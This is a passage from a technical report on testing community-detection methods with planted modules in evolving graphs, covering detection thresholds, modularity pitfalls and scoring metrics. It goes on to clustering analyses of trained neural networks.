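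The number of groups relative to the size of the graph also matters. In *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than $\sqrt{n}$ Communities (II)*, Carpentier, Giraud and Verzelen (2025) explain that the Kesten–Stigum threshold is the limit for efficient methods only when a graph of $n$ units has fewer than about $\sqrt{n}$ groups. With more groups, efficient methods can succeed at weaker contrasts. In a graph of 1,000 units, the change comes at about 32 modules, a plausible number for a neural network.

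### What a sequence of snapshots adds

If nodes tend to keep their labels, earlier and later snapshots contain evidence about their current labels. Ghasemian and colleagues calculated how much this helps in their model, where a node keeps its label with probability $\eta$ at each step and otherwise draws a new one. They joined the snapshots into one graph by adding temporal edges, which link each node to its copies in the previous and next snapshots. In this graph, a label passes along an ordinary edge with probability $\lambda$ and along a temporal edge with probability $\eta$.

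Following edges outwards again gives a tree, but with two types of branch. Someone who arrives at a node by an ordinary edge can continue along $c$ further ordinary edges on average, or along two temporal edges, one into the past and one into the future. Someone who arrives by a temporal edge can also continue along $c$ ordinary edges, but along only one temporal edge, because the other leads back. As in the single graph, each ordinary edge contributes a factor $\lambda^2$ to the squared signal-to-noise ratio, and each temporal edge contributes $\eta^2$. With $a = c\lambda^2$ and $b = \eta^2$, this gives the matrix

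$$M = \begin{pmatrix} a & a \\ 2b & b \end{pmatrix},$$

where the columns stand for the type of edge just used and the rows for the type of the next one. Evidence from far away survives if the largest eigenvalue of $M$, its long-run growth factor per step, is greater than 1. The eigenvalue equals 1 when the determinant of $M - I$ is zero:

$$(a - 1)(b - 1) - 2ab = 0.$$

Solving for $a$ and putting the original symbols back shows that detection requires

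$$c\lambda^2 > \frac{1-\eta^2}{1+\eta^2}.$$

For $\eta = 0$ the right-hand side is 1, which is the static threshold. For $\eta = 0.9$ it is 0.105. With two groups and a mean degree of 16, this lowers the gap needed from 8 to about 2.6. A node then has on average only 8.6 edges inside its group and 7.4 outside, but the groups can still be detected from a long enough sequence of snapshots. Most of the reduction comes at higher $\eta$, since $\eta = 0.5$ lowers the gap only to 6.2. If nodes never change groups, any gap is enough, because adding up the snapshots gives an increasingly dense graph.

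The formula assumes infinitely many nodes and snapshots. Ghasemian and colleagues tested it on sequences of 40 snapshots with 512 nodes, averaging over 100 sequences for each setting. Accuracy fell to chance level near the predicted line for both of their algorithms, belief propagation and a faster one based on eigenvectors. The team gave both algorithms the correct values of $c$, $\eta$ and $c_{\text{out}}/c_{\text{in}}$, which a researcher with real data would have to estimate. It is conjectured, but not proven even for two groups, that no other method can do better than chance below the line.

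Much of the gain depends on the model redrawing every edge at every step. An appendix to *Community detection in sparse time-evolving graphs with a dynamical Bethe-Hessian* (2020) considers a variant in which each pair of nodes keeps its previous state with probability $\xi$. The new edges in a snapshot then behave like a block-model graph with $1-\xi$ times as many edges. If only these edges provide new information and $\xi$ is 0.8, the dynamic threshold rises from a gap of 2.6 to about 5.8.

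Persistent edges also make the current groups harder to detect from a single snapshot. With $\eta = 0.9$ and $\xi = 0.8$, the gap needed rises from 8 to about 14 under the formula of Barucca and colleagues. A gap of 2.6 is therefore far too low an estimate for neighbouring checkpoints of a neural network.

How long edges last can help a method recover modules if it depends on which modules the edges connect. Zhang, Moore and Newman (2016), in *Random graph models for dynamic networks*, describe two edges that are each present in half the snapshots, one switching on and off quickly and the other slowly. They can't be told apart from a single snapshot, but their histories differ. A method that models how edges appear and disappear can use such differences as further evidence of the modules.

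### When two merging modules count as one

The threshold also affects the answer key of a benchmark. Granell and colleagues use it to decide when their two merging modules have become one. For two modules of $n$ nodes each, the static condition turns into

$$p_{\text{in}} - p^* = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{in}} + p^*}{n}},$$

where $p^*$ is the density of edges between the modules at the moment of merging. With $n = 32$ and $p_{\text{in}} = 0.5$, the solution is $p^* \approx 0.34$. With $p_{\text{out}} = 0.05$, the density between the modules reaches this value about 32% of the way into the cycle. The planted answer is therefore a single module from about step 32 to step 68 of 100, although the densities are equal only at step 50.

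This choice is a reasonable convention. The formula holds for large sparse graphs, but this graph has 64 nodes with about 26 edges each at the merge point. Granell and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and consider the approximation adequate. However, the number of edges in such a dense graph varies less than the formula assumes, because the variance of a single edge is $p(1-p)$ and the sparse formula uses $p$. Using the exact variance moves the merge point to a density of about 0.38, about 36% into the cycle. Whether a method should still report two modules at step 34 therefore depends on which variance is used.

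The convention is also a poor fit for methods that use several snapshots. The threshold marks the point where one snapshot is no longer enough to tell the two groups apart. But no node changes sides during the merge, so a method that also uses the snapshot from step 20 can easily separate the groups at step 40. This counts as an error under the answer key, so it makes sense to score the steps between 32 and 68 separately.

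### Following a module through time

A method that recovers the right groups in every snapshot may still fail to identify which group in one snapshot continues which group in the next. Matias and Miele (2015), in *Statistical clustering of temporal networks through a dynamic stochastic block model*, illustrate this with a graph of 12 nodes. Node 1 has many edges throughout. At first, nodes 2 to 6 are tightly connected to each other and nodes 7 to 12 have few connections. In the next snapshot, nodes 7 to 12 are tightly connected and nodes 2 to 6 have few connections. Either the tight group and the loose group exchanged all their members, or both groups kept their members while one loosened and the other tightened. The edges fit both explanations equally well.

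Matias and Miele show that more data would not settle the matter. They compare two models with two groups each:

- In one model, no node ever changes group and all connection probabilities stay constant.
- In the other, every node changes group at every step, and the two groups exchange their internal connection probabilities at the same time.

Any given sequence of graphs is equally likely under both models. So if memberships and connection probabilities can both vary freely, no method can recover the history of the groups, however many nodes or snapshots there are.

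Their solution is to define a group by its internal connection probability. If each group has a different probability and keeps it over time, its history can in general be recovered. This does not work for the planted partition model, where all groups have the same internal probability and differ only in their members. For that model, a method also needs an assumption about how nodes move between groups. Ghasemian and colleagues assume that a node is more likely to keep its label than to take any other.

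The problem appeared in simulations with 100 nodes in two groups, $p_{\text{in}} = 0.3$ and $p_{\text{out}} = 0.1$. These groups are easy to detect because their gap of 20 is well above the static threshold of about 9. Matias and Miele's method found the groups within each snapshot almost perfectly. But when nodes changed groups often, for example with probability 0.4 per step, its agreement with the planted groups over the whole sequence could be low because it had mixed up the groups between snapshots.

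Training a neural network can change both which nodes belong to a module and how strongly they connect to each other. If a benchmark lets both change freely, the planted history is only one of several that fit the graphs. To score whether a method follows modules correctly, the researcher has to constrain the changes, for example by fixing the internal density or limiting how many nodes can move at once.

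### Where modularity maximization goes wrong

Some failures come from the quantity that a method optimizes. Many popular methods, including the Louvain and Leiden algorithms, look for the partition with the highest modularity. This is the share of edges inside groups minus the share expected in a random graph with the same degrees:

$$Q = \sum_A \left[\frac{e(A)}{m} - \left(\frac{\text{vol}(A)}{2m}\right)^2\right].$$

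Here $m$ is the number of edges in the graph, $e(A)$ is the number inside group $A$, and $\text{vol}(A)$ is the sum of the degrees of its nodes.

A high $Q$ does not show that a graph has modules. The formula subtracts what a fixed partition would get by chance, but the algorithm searches an enormous number of partitions and keeps the best. *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks* gives the example of a large random graph in which every node has three edges. It has no modules, but it can be cut in half so that only about 11% of the edges cross the cut, which gives $Q = 0.89 - 0.5 = 0.39$. Granell and colleagues' two modules, which are ten times denser inside than between them, have a $Q$ of about 0.41 before they start to merge.

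The effect is weaker in graphs with more edges. Bhamidi, Gamarnik and colleagues (2026) report in *The Stochastic Block Model Has the Overlap Graph Property for Modularity* that the highest modularity of a random graph is typically of the order of $1/\sqrt{c}$. They also show that a planted partition has a modularity of about $\lambda(1 - 1/k)$. At the static threshold, $\lambda$ equals $1/\sqrt{c}$, so the planted partition's modularity is of the same order as that of the best partition of a graph with no modules. A value of $Q$ therefore needs to be compared with the values that the same algorithm finds in random graphs with the same degrees.

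Modularity can also hide modules that are plainly there. Merging two groups $A$ and $B$ raises $Q$ whenever the number of edges between them is greater than

$$\frac{\text{vol}(A)\,\text{vol}(B)}{2m}.$$

The number of edges expected by chance between two small groups shrinks as the whole graph grows. Once it falls below 1, merging the groups raises modularity even if only a single edge connects them. Fortunato and Barthélemy described this problem, known as the resolution limit, in 2007.

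In a ring of five-node cliques, each joined to the next by one edge, every clique has ten internal edges and a volume of 22. Merging two neighbouring cliques raises $Q$ if $2m$ is greater than $22^2 = 484$. Each clique adds 11 edges to the graph, counting one link, so this happens once there are more than 22 cliques. With 30 cliques, the partition with one module per clique has a $Q$ of 0.876, and the partition that joins them in pairs has 0.888. Adding cliques elsewhere in the ring can therefore make $Q$ favour merging two cliques that have not changed. In an evolving graph, a new module can stay hidden in this way until it has grown large enough.

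The standard planted test with a few large, equal groups doesn't reveal the resolution limit. Two such groups of size $s$ have about $s^2c_{\text{out}}/n$ edges between them, and merging them increases modularity only if they have more than $s^2c/n$. Since $c_{\text{out}}$ is smaller than $c$ whenever the groups are modules, merging them never increases modularity. A benchmark has to include small modules in a large graph to expose the limit.

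Bhamidi and colleagues studied the favourable case, with a fixed number of equal modules and enough edges. They found that any partition into at most $k$ groups whose modularity is close enough to the maximum is also close to the planted partition. But if there are at least three modules, a partition that merges two of them and gets the rest right has a high modularity, and a search that moves one node at a time can get stuck there.

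With four modules, the planted partition has a modularity $Q$ of about $0.75\lambda$, and the partition with two modules merged has about $0.625\lambda$. To recover the planted partition from the merged one, the search has to move one of the merged modules, a quarter of all nodes, into a new group. The first nodes to move are separated from most of their neighbours, so $Q$ falls. Even on the best route, it falls to about $0.583\lambda$ when a third of the module has moved, and returns to its starting value only when two thirds have moved. Bhamidi and colleagues prove that a search which makes random single moves and favours high modularity strongly enough takes time exponential in the number of nodes to escape the merged partition.

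Louvain and Leiden also have a phase that is not limited to single moves, which the theorem doesn't cover. The trap also disappears if the search considers only partitions into equal groups, but this helps only when the real modules are equal in size. The result is a particular concern for evolving graphs because, just after a module splits, the partition from the previous snapshot still has both halves in one group. If the halves are as large as the other modules, this is the trap in the theorem. A method that starts each search from its previous answer could keep reporting the old module long after the split.

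## Scoring recovered modules against the planted ones

The last step of a planted test is to compare the modules the method found with the planted ones. The score can't depend on the modules' names, because the method isn't given the researcher's labels. With a sequence of snapshots, the researcher also needs separate scores for whether the method tracked each module over time and whether it detected merges and splits.

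### Comparing two partitions

Most scores start from a contingency table, which has a row for each planted module and a column for each group that the method found. The entry $m_{ij}$ is the number of nodes that planted module $i$ and found group $j$ have in common. Suppose a researcher plants three modules of four nodes, and the method finds C but merges A and B:

| | Found group X | Found group Y |
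|---|---|---|
| Planted module A | 4 | 0 |
| Planted module B | 4 | 0 |
| Planted module C | 0 | 4 |

Mutual information measures how much a node's found group reveals about its planted module. Without the method's answer, a random node could be in any of three equally likely modules, which is an uncertainty, or entropy, of $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits. The answer removes all of this uncertainty for the four nodes in Y. For the eight nodes in X it leaves a choice between two modules, which is one bit. On average 0.667 bits remain, so the mutual information is 0.918 bits. The general formula is

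$$I = \sum_{i,j} \frac{m_{ij}}{n} \log_2 \frac{n\,m_{ij}}{a_i b_j},$$

where $n$ is the number of nodes, $a_i$ is the size of planted module $i$ and $b_j$ is the size of found group $j$. Normalized mutual information (NMI) usually divides $I$ by the average entropy of the two partitions, so that identical partitions score 1. The found partition has an entropy of 0.918 bits, which gives an NMI of $0.918/1.252 = 0.73$.

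The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of nodes instead. Let $P$ be the number of pairs that share a planted module, $F$ the number that share a found group, $S$ the number that share both, and $T$ the number of all pairs. If the method had filled groups of the same sizes at random, it would have put $PF/T$ pairs together correctly on average. The ARI subtracts this number from both the actual result and the best possible one:

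$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - PF/T}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P+F) - PF/T}.$$

In the example, $S = 18$, $P = 18$, $F = 34$ and $T = 66$. Random groups would get 9.3 pairs right on average, so the ARI is 0.52.

The two scores differ mainly because of this correction for chance. Without it, counting pairs would give $18/26 = 0.69$, which is close to the NMI. The correction lowers the score a lot because random groups would get half as many pairs right as the method did. Applying the same correction to mutual information gives the adjusted mutual information (AMI). Random groups share only 0.16 bits with the planted modules, so the AMI is still 0.69.

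The correction matters most when a method returns many small groups. A method that put each of the 12 nodes in its own group would have an NMI of 0.61, although that grouping contains no information about the modules. Its ARI and AMI would be 0.

This bias can change which method looks best. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) compares algorithms on LFR graphs. One algorithm maximized a version of modularity with a setting that favours small modules. It found far too many modules on many graphs, but still scored higher than ordinary modularity maximization under the usual NMI. It even received credit under NMI on graphs with modules so weak that, by most other measures, every method failed. The paper recommends a "reduced" mutual information, which also subtracts the information needed to describe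 the contingency table.

They also object to averaging the two entropies, because the divisor then depends on the method's answer and can change which of two answers scores higher. They propose dividing by the planted entropy alone, which would lower the 0.73 in the example to 0.58. Others divide by the smaller entropy, which would give the merged answer a perfect score. An NMI is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper says how it was normalized.

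NMI and ARI also fail when the planted partition is a single module, as it is for part of the merge-split benchmark of Granell and colleagues. If a method finds the merged module of 64 nodes but leaves out one node, both scores are 0, because every node has the same planted label and knowing its recovered group adds no information about that label. Granell and colleagues mainly use the normalized variation of information (NVI), which adds up the uncertainty that each partition leaves about the other. NVI is 0 for identical partitions and about 0.02 in this case, which reflects how small the error is.

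### Scoring a whole sequence

The simplest way to score a sequence is to score each snapshot and take the average. But this ignores whether a module keeps its identity between snapshots. Suppose two modules of ten nodes each stay the same across two snapshots, and the method finds both each time but swaps their labels in the second. The ARI is 1 at each snapshot, even though the labels show every node changing module.

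A longitudinal score detects this. Cazabet and colleagues treat each node at each snapshot as a separate item and calculate one ARI or AMI over all the items. In the example, each planted module contains 20 of the 40 items, and the method puts ten of those 20 in each of its two groups. Chance would produce almost exactly this split, so the ARI is −0.03.

How much an error lowers the longitudinal ARI depends on when it happens. Suppose the same two modules last for 100 snapshots and the method renames one of them once. The score is 0.75 if the renaming happens halfway through and 0.91 if it happens ten snapshots before the end.

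Granell and colleagues proposed windowed scores, which cover a few snapshots at a time. Each node gets a list of the groups it belongs to over the window, and nodes with the same list form one group. An ordinary score then compares the groups formed from the planted lists with those formed from the found lists. In their example, two methods each misplace one of eight nodes at each of three steps. The first always misplaces the same node, and the second misplaces a different node each time. At any single step, both methods have an NVI of 0.29. Over the three steps together, the NVI is still 0.29 for the first method but 0.39 for the second.

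In a larger test, scoring over windows also revealed a benefit that scoring one snapshot at a time would have missed. Granell and colleagues ran a modularity method that can link each node to its copies in neighbouring snapshots. On the merge-split benchmark, the mean squared NVI per snapshot was 0.085 without these links and 0.088 with strong ones. Over windows of five snapshots, strong links reduced it from 0.443 to 0.192.

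However, a windowed score still does not detect the swapped names. The planted lists A-A and B-B match the found lists X-Y and Y-X perfectly, because the score tests whether nodes move together. Only a longitudinal score tests whether a module keeps its name.

Smoothness scores measure how steady a method's answer is over time, without using the planted modules. Cazabet and colleagues use three: the similarity of successive partitions, how rarely nodes change label, and how few different labels a node has over the whole run. The score based on label changes is sensitive to brief errors, and the one based on the number of different labels is sensitive to lasting errors. A method that always puts all nodes in one group is perfectly smooth, so a smoothness score is useful only alongside an accuracy score.

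### The ship of Theseus

A longitudinal score needs a planted name for every module at every step, and sometimes more than one naming is reasonable. In the ship of Theseus case, for example, the old name could go to the module whose members have all been replaced or to the one that the original members form later.

Cazabet and Rossetti (2019), in *Challenges in Community Discovery on Temporal Networks*, point out that every tracking method chooses which later group keeps a module's name, usually without saying so. The common approach matches each group to the most similar group in the next snapshot. If a module of eight nodes replaces one member at a time, each version shares seven of its eight nodes with the next. The match is easy at every step, so the module keeps its name even after all its members have changed. A method that also compares groups far apart in time is more likely to give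 the name to a module that the original members form later.

The choice of which later module keeps the original's name can greatly affect the score. Suppose the original module lasts ten steps, and after the replacement both later modules exist side by side for ten steps. If the answer key assigns the old name to one of them and the method assigns it to the other, the longitudinal ARI over these three stretches is only 0.10, although every partition is correct. In a test with gradual replacement, the researcher should therefore either accept both histories or state in advance which kind of continuity the method should follow.

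*DISRL* (2026) largely avoids the problem by following the module around a chosen node and comparing its predicted members with the true ones at each snapshot. This works well if the researcher cares about a particular node, but it doesn't give a history of all the modules.

### Six methods on the same histories

Cazabet and colleagues tested six methods on graphs whose modules merge and split at random. The graphs had about 100 nodes and 1,200 snapshots on average, and the team repeated each experiment 20 times. All six methods rely on modularity, so the differences in their results come mainly from how they handle change over time.

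| Method | How it uses time | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| No-Smoothing | Runs the Louvain algorithm on each snapshot, then matches groups in neighbouring snapshots | Among the most accurate per snapshot; best longitudinal scores for clear modules |
| Implicit-Global | Starts Louvain from the previous partition | Very smooth, less accurate per snapshot |
| DYNAMO | Updates the previous partition only where the graph has changed | Fastest on large graphs; usually the least smooth |
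| Smoothed-Graph | Adds weak links between nodes that were in the same group in the previous snapshot | Very smooth; often the best longitudinal scores for blurred modules |
| Transversal-Network | Joins all snapshots into one graph | Among the most accurate per snapshot, but not smooth |
| Label-Smoothing | Runs Louvain on each snapshot, then clusters similar groups from all snapshots | Usually the steadiest labels; sometimes the best longitudinal scores for blurred modules |

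No method was best overall. When the modules were clear, searching each snapshot separately was accurate enough that smoothing added little. Once the modules were blurred, separate searches became unstable and smoothing helped.

The team also ran the methods on a short scripted history and identified three types of error. In a glitch, a single node briefly switches groups. In identity loss, a brief disturbance makes a module lose its name although most of its members stay. No-Smoothing repeatedly renamed the ship-of-Theseus module in this way. In oversimplification, a method merges distinct modules to make the history smoother, as Smoothed-Graph did with two modules in the script. Smoothing reduced the first two errors but could cause the third.

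The longitudinal results also depend on how the researchers named the planted modules. After a merge or split, they gave the existing name to the most similar module, and they used the same rule to name the groups found by four of the six methods. Label-Smoothing names its groups differently, so it could lose points for a history that is just as reasonable.

A more serious problem with starting from the previous partition, as Implicit-Global does, is that the method can miss splits. *Benchmarking Evolutionary Community Detection Algorithms in Dynamic Networks* (Paoletti, Gioacchini and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on sudden changes, using 100 LFR graphs for each type of change and making the change at step 10 of 20. A change counted as detected once the method's partition was closer to the final planted partition than to the first one. Louvain detected 88% of splits when it started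 afresh at each snapshot, but only 4% when it started from its previous partition. A third version, which also starts from the previous partition but first breaks up any module whose contribution to modularity has fallen, detected 94%.

Bhamidi and colleagues analysed this kind of trap, where a search that starts with two modules merged has trouble separating them. In a separate experiment, where modules merged, split, appeared or vanished gradually over 100 snapshots, starting from the previous answer made the results steadier. A researcher who looked only at how steady the results were would have preferred the version that missed nearly every sudden split. In *CoDÆN*, Paoletti, Gioacchini and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to the Leiden algorithm and again report that methods started from their previous solution fail to identify splits and births.

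The detection rule can also be misleading. When new modules appeared suddenly, the version that started from its previous answer satisfied the rule in 98% of cases because it had moved closer to the planted partition. But it had not found the new modules, so its partitions had an AMI of only 0.60 with the final planted ones, compared with 0.97 for the third version.

### Counting events

To score events, a researcher first needs a rule for identifying births, deaths, merges and splits in a sequence of partitions. Cazabet and Rossetti describe an event graph, in which each node is a module at a particular time and arrows lead to the modules that continue it. A module with no incoming arrow marks a birth, and one with two or more marks a merge. A module with no outgoing arrow marks a death, and one with two or more marks a split. The researcher doesn't have to decide which part of a split module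 keeps its name, but still has to choose how much two modules must overlap to be joined by an arrow.

That choice has a large effect. Bródka, Saganowski and Kazienko (2012), in *GED*, divided 21 months of university email into 14 overlapping periods and found groups in each with Louvain. Their rule compares two groups in successive periods by how much of each is contained in the other, giving more weight to important members. Raising both thresholds from 50% to 100% on the same groups reduced the number of events found from 1,231 to 663, and the number of merges from 269 to 80. Failla, Cazabet and colleagues (2024), in *Describing group evolution in temporal data using multi-faceted events*, call the usual event types "often arbitrarily defined" and propose descriptions in which a change can be partly a merge and partly something else. A planted test should at least apply the same rule and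 thresholds to the planted history and the found one.

Even with a fixed rule, small errors in the partitions can produce many false events while barely lowering an average score over nodes or pairs. Suppose ten modules of ten nodes each stay the same over 100 snapshots. In 25 separate snapshots, the method wrongly splits one module in half, then rejoins the halves in the next snapshot. The ARI is 0.97 in those 25 snapshots and 1 in the others, so it averages 0.99, but the method reports 25 false splits and 25 false merges.

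In DynBenchmark, a larger study, Brisson and colleagues ran Louvain, Infomap and Walktrap on their 9,600 planted histories and matched the groups between snapshots. Infomap and Walktrap both look for groups that a random walk along the edges tends to stay in. Louvain's partitions had an NMI above 0.8 when $p_{\text{in}}$ was 0.5 and $p_{\text{out}}$ was at most 0.05. Infomap was much more sensitive to edges between modules, and Walktrap was the most robust.

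They then tested whether the algorithms followed nodes as they moved between modules, by grouping nodes according to their module at one time and at a later time. When only a quarter of a module's members stayed from one step to the next, Louvain and Walktrap had an NMI of about 0.9 and Infomap about 0.6. With so much movement, the nodes fall into many small groups, which raises the NMI even for a wrong answer. Two unrelated divisions of 280 nodes into 28 equal groups have an average NMI of about 0.37, so Infomap's 0.6 is much closer to chance than it seems.

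Brisson and colleagues tested event detection by comparing Louvain and Infomap on histories in which half the members stayed. An existing program sorted the changes into twelve types. Both algorithms counted some types well, including modules that dissolved, but consistently miscounted others. Louvain reported too many new modules early on and too many partial merges throughout. Infomap counted new modules correctly but reported too many merges early on and too much growth later. Louvain's good scores for partitions and node movement therefore did not guarantee accurate event counts, so a test of event detection with planted modules has to score the events themselves.

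This test compares event totals, which is lenient because a method that misses one merge and invents another at the same step still gets the correct total. A stricter test would match each reported event to a planted one by type, time and members, and count missed and false events separately.

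## Methods that look for modules in trained neural networks

A planted graph can test any method that returns a partition, but researchers who look for modules in trained neural networks have mostly checked their methods in other ways. Nearly all of these methods follow the same steps:

1. Choose the nodes, usually the units of the network.
2. Choose what an edge between two nodes measures.
3. Divide the graph into groups with an algorithm.
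4. Compare the result with a null model, a randomized graph that keeps some properties of the real one.
5. Remove or change each group in the network to find out what it does.

A planted graph mainly tests the third step, because its nodes and edges are already fixed and it has no behaviour to measure after removing a group.

### Choosing nodes and edges

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats every unit with at least one non-zero weight as a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, the nodes are channels. A channel is the set of one filter's responses at every position in the image. The weight of the edge between two channels in neighbouring layers is the sum of the absolute filter weights that connect them.

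Weights are the simplest choice of edge because they require no data, but a large weight does not always have a large effect on the output. Correlations between activations require data, but they can link any two units, including units in the same layer. Hod and colleagues used rank correlations, which also capture relationships that are monotonic but not linear. Other researchers use gradients, which measure how much a small change in one quantity changes another. Shilov and colleagues used attributions in their graph of Llama-3.1-8B, which estimate how much each unit contributed to a particular output.

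How edges are defined determines what a group means. Units grouped by their weights have similar wiring, units grouped by correlation respond to similar inputs, and units grouped by attribution affect similar outputs. The same network could have different groups under each definition.

### Spectral clustering and the n-cut

Filan and colleagues and Hod and colleagues both divide the graph by spectral clustering, which looks for a partition with a low n-cut. Let $A_{ij}$ be the weight of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, and let the degree $d_i$ be the total edge weight at node $i$. The volume $\text{vol}(X)$ of a group $X$ is the sum of its nodes' degrees, and $W(X, \bar{X})$ is the total weight of the edges that leave the group. The n-cut of a partition into $k$ groups is

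$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \ldots, X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Each term is the share of a group's edge weight that leads out of the group, so the n-cut lies between 0 and $k$. Dividing it by $k$ gives the average share. If a large graph has no modules, a random division into equal groups has an n-cut of about $k - 1$. Hod and colleagues multiply the sum by one half, so their n-cut for the same partition is half as large.

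The eight-node example from the start of the report becomes a weighted graph if edges have weight 0.8 within a planted group and 0.1 between groups. Every node then has degree 2.8, and each group has volume 11.2. The 16 edges between the groups have a total weight of 1.6, so the planted partition has an n-cut of $2 \times 1.6/11.2 = 0.29$. A partition that puts two nodes from each planted group into each half has an n-cut of 1.29.

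Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently for every large graph. Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem:

1. Put the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and compute the Laplacian $L = D - A$ and the normalized Laplacian $L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}L$.
2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $L_{\text{norm}}$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector contains one number for every node.
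3. Use these numbers as coordinates, so that each node becomes a point in $k$-dimensional space.
4. Group the points with the k-means algorithm. It starts with $k$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle.

The method works because the eigenvalue $\lambda$ of an eigenvector $u$ is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}(u_i - u_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i u_i^2}.$$

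For $\lambda$ to be small, nodes joined by a strong edge must have similar values, which places them close together in step 3. In the eight-node graph, the first eigenvector has the same value at every node and an eigenvalue of 0. The second eigenvector is 1 in one planted group and −1 in the other. Its eigenvalue is 0.29, the same as the n-cut of the planted partition. The eight nodes therefore map to two points, which k-means separates easily.

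The researcher has to choose $k$, and the algorithm returns $k$ groups even if the graph has no modules. A low n-cut can also be misleading. Filan and colleagues retrained some networks whose n-cut was near zero because a few units had almost no connection to the rest.

### Three networks hidden in one

An earlier method, from *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017), groups units one layer at a time by their connections to the neighbouring layers. It does not assume that modules have dense internal connections.

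They first treat every weight above a threshold in absolute value as a connection and ignore the rest. Each group $c$ in a layer then has a connection profile. The number $\tau_{c,i}$ is the probability that a connection into the group comes from unit $i$ of the previous layer, and $\tau'_{c,j}$ is the probability that a connection out of it goes to unit $j$ of the next. The probability that unit $k$ belongs to group $c$ is proportional to

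$$\pi_c \prod_i \tau_{c,i}^{A_{ik}} \prod_j (\tau'_{c,j})^{B_{kj}},$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of the layer's units in the group. Here $A_{ik}$ is 1 if unit $i$ connects to unit $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $B_{kj}$ does the same for connections to the next layer. The algorithm starts with random profiles, computes these probabilities, uses them to update the profiles, and repeats this 200 times. Watanabe and colleagues ran it ten times for each layer and kept the result that fitted best.

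To test its method against a known answer, this study created three small networks with random weights, each with 15 inputs, 15 hidden units and 15 outputs. It generated data from each network, joined the data, and trained a new network with 45 units per layer on the result. The method split the trained network into three parts that matched the three source networks.

They then made the task harder by adding 1 to 10 bundles of connections between the source networks. The method still grouped the units almost correctly with up to seven bundles, but failed with eight or more. The paper shows these results as drawings, without an agreement score such as the ARI, so they are hard to compare with results from other methods.

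In this test the modules are planted in the process that generates the data, and the new network has to learn them. This makes the test more realistic than one on a block-model graph but makes failures harder to interpret. If the method doesn't find three groups, it may have missed them, or the trained network may not contain them.

Watanabe and colleagues also tested whether modular networks generalize better. The usual modularity formula doesn't suit a layered graph, so they first linked units according to how many neighbours they shared. On data from three independent sources, networks with higher modularity usually had lower error on new data, with correlations as strong as −0.61. For networks trained on statistics about Japanese municipalities, the correlation was only −0.03. High modularity may therefore predict better generalization only when the task has separate parts.

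The follow-up, *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, keeps positive and negative weights apart and measures what each group does. To find a group's effect on output $j$, it replaces the activations of all units in the group with their averages over the training data. If $y_j^{(s)}$ is the original output for example $s$ and $z_j^{(s)}$ is the output after the replacement, the effect over $n$ examples is

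$$v_{cj} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \left(y_j^{(s)} - z_j^{(s)}\right)^2}.$$

Replacing an input with its average similarly shows how much the group depends on that input. In another network trained on data from three hidden sources, each group depended mainly on one source's inputs and affected mainly that source's outputs. When applied to a network that classified simple drawings, the method showed which pixels a group used, but not whether the group responded to coloured or blank pixels.

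### Comparison with shuffled networks

Filan and colleagues mainly asked whether training makes a network easier to divide. A first version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used four groups and compared each trained network with 320 shuffled ones. The 2021 paper used 12 groups and, in most experiments, 50 shuffled networks.

The researchers trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units to recognize handwritten digits or items of clothing. They then trained them further while pruning 90% of the weights (setting them to zero). A score, like modularity, is hard to interpret without a comparison to shuffled networks, so they made each shuffled network by randomly rearranging the entries of every weight matrix and ran the same spectral clustering on it.

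The table gives average results after pruning. Dropout switches off random units during training, L1 regularization penalizes the absolute values of the weights, and L2 regularization penalizes their squares.

| Data and training | n-cut of trained networks | n-cut of shuffled networks | Trained networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no regularization | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
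| Digits, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Digits, L2 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Random images that the networks failed to learn | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| Random images that the networks memorized | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |

The difference in the first row is almost ten times the standard deviation of the shuffled n-cuts, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. On average, 74% of the edge weight at a group's units leads out of the group, compared with 77% in the shuffled networks. Even with dropout, the figure is 70%. The 2020 version described its networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense", and the later results fit that description.

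Large image networks show the same contrast. All six that Filan and colleagues tested had significantly lower n-cuts than their shuffled versions. One of them, ResNet-50, had an n-cut of 4.125, while the average over 100 shuffles was 4.185. This gap is about 60 standard deviations but less than 2% of the n-cut.

The last two rows of the table are for networks trained on random images. When the network learned nothing, training had no effect on relative clusterability, so the groups are not an automatic result of the training algorithm. Groups did appear when the network memorized 3,000 random images with random labels. This task has no meaningful parts, so a low n-cut is not evidence that the groups perform separate sub-tasks.

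Filan and colleagues also designed tasks that they expected to produce modules. In one, each image showed two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could process the two halves separately before combining them. In a control task, both halves showed the same digit and the network had to name it. After pruning, networks trained on the sum had an n-cut 0.72 lower than that of their shuffled versions, compared with 0.11 lower in the control. With clothing images, the two differences were much closer to each other, at 0.41 and 0.35. In another experiment, networks trained on a mixture of two datasets had n-cuts between those of networks trained on each dataset alone, although the researchers had expected lower ones.

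The result also depends on the number of groups. In a separate check with and without dropout, results were similar for 4, 7 and 10 groups, but with two groups none of the 40 pruned networks was significantly more clusterable than its shuffles. In small convolutional networks with 12 groups, no pruned network was more clusterable than all its shuffles under any form of regularization.

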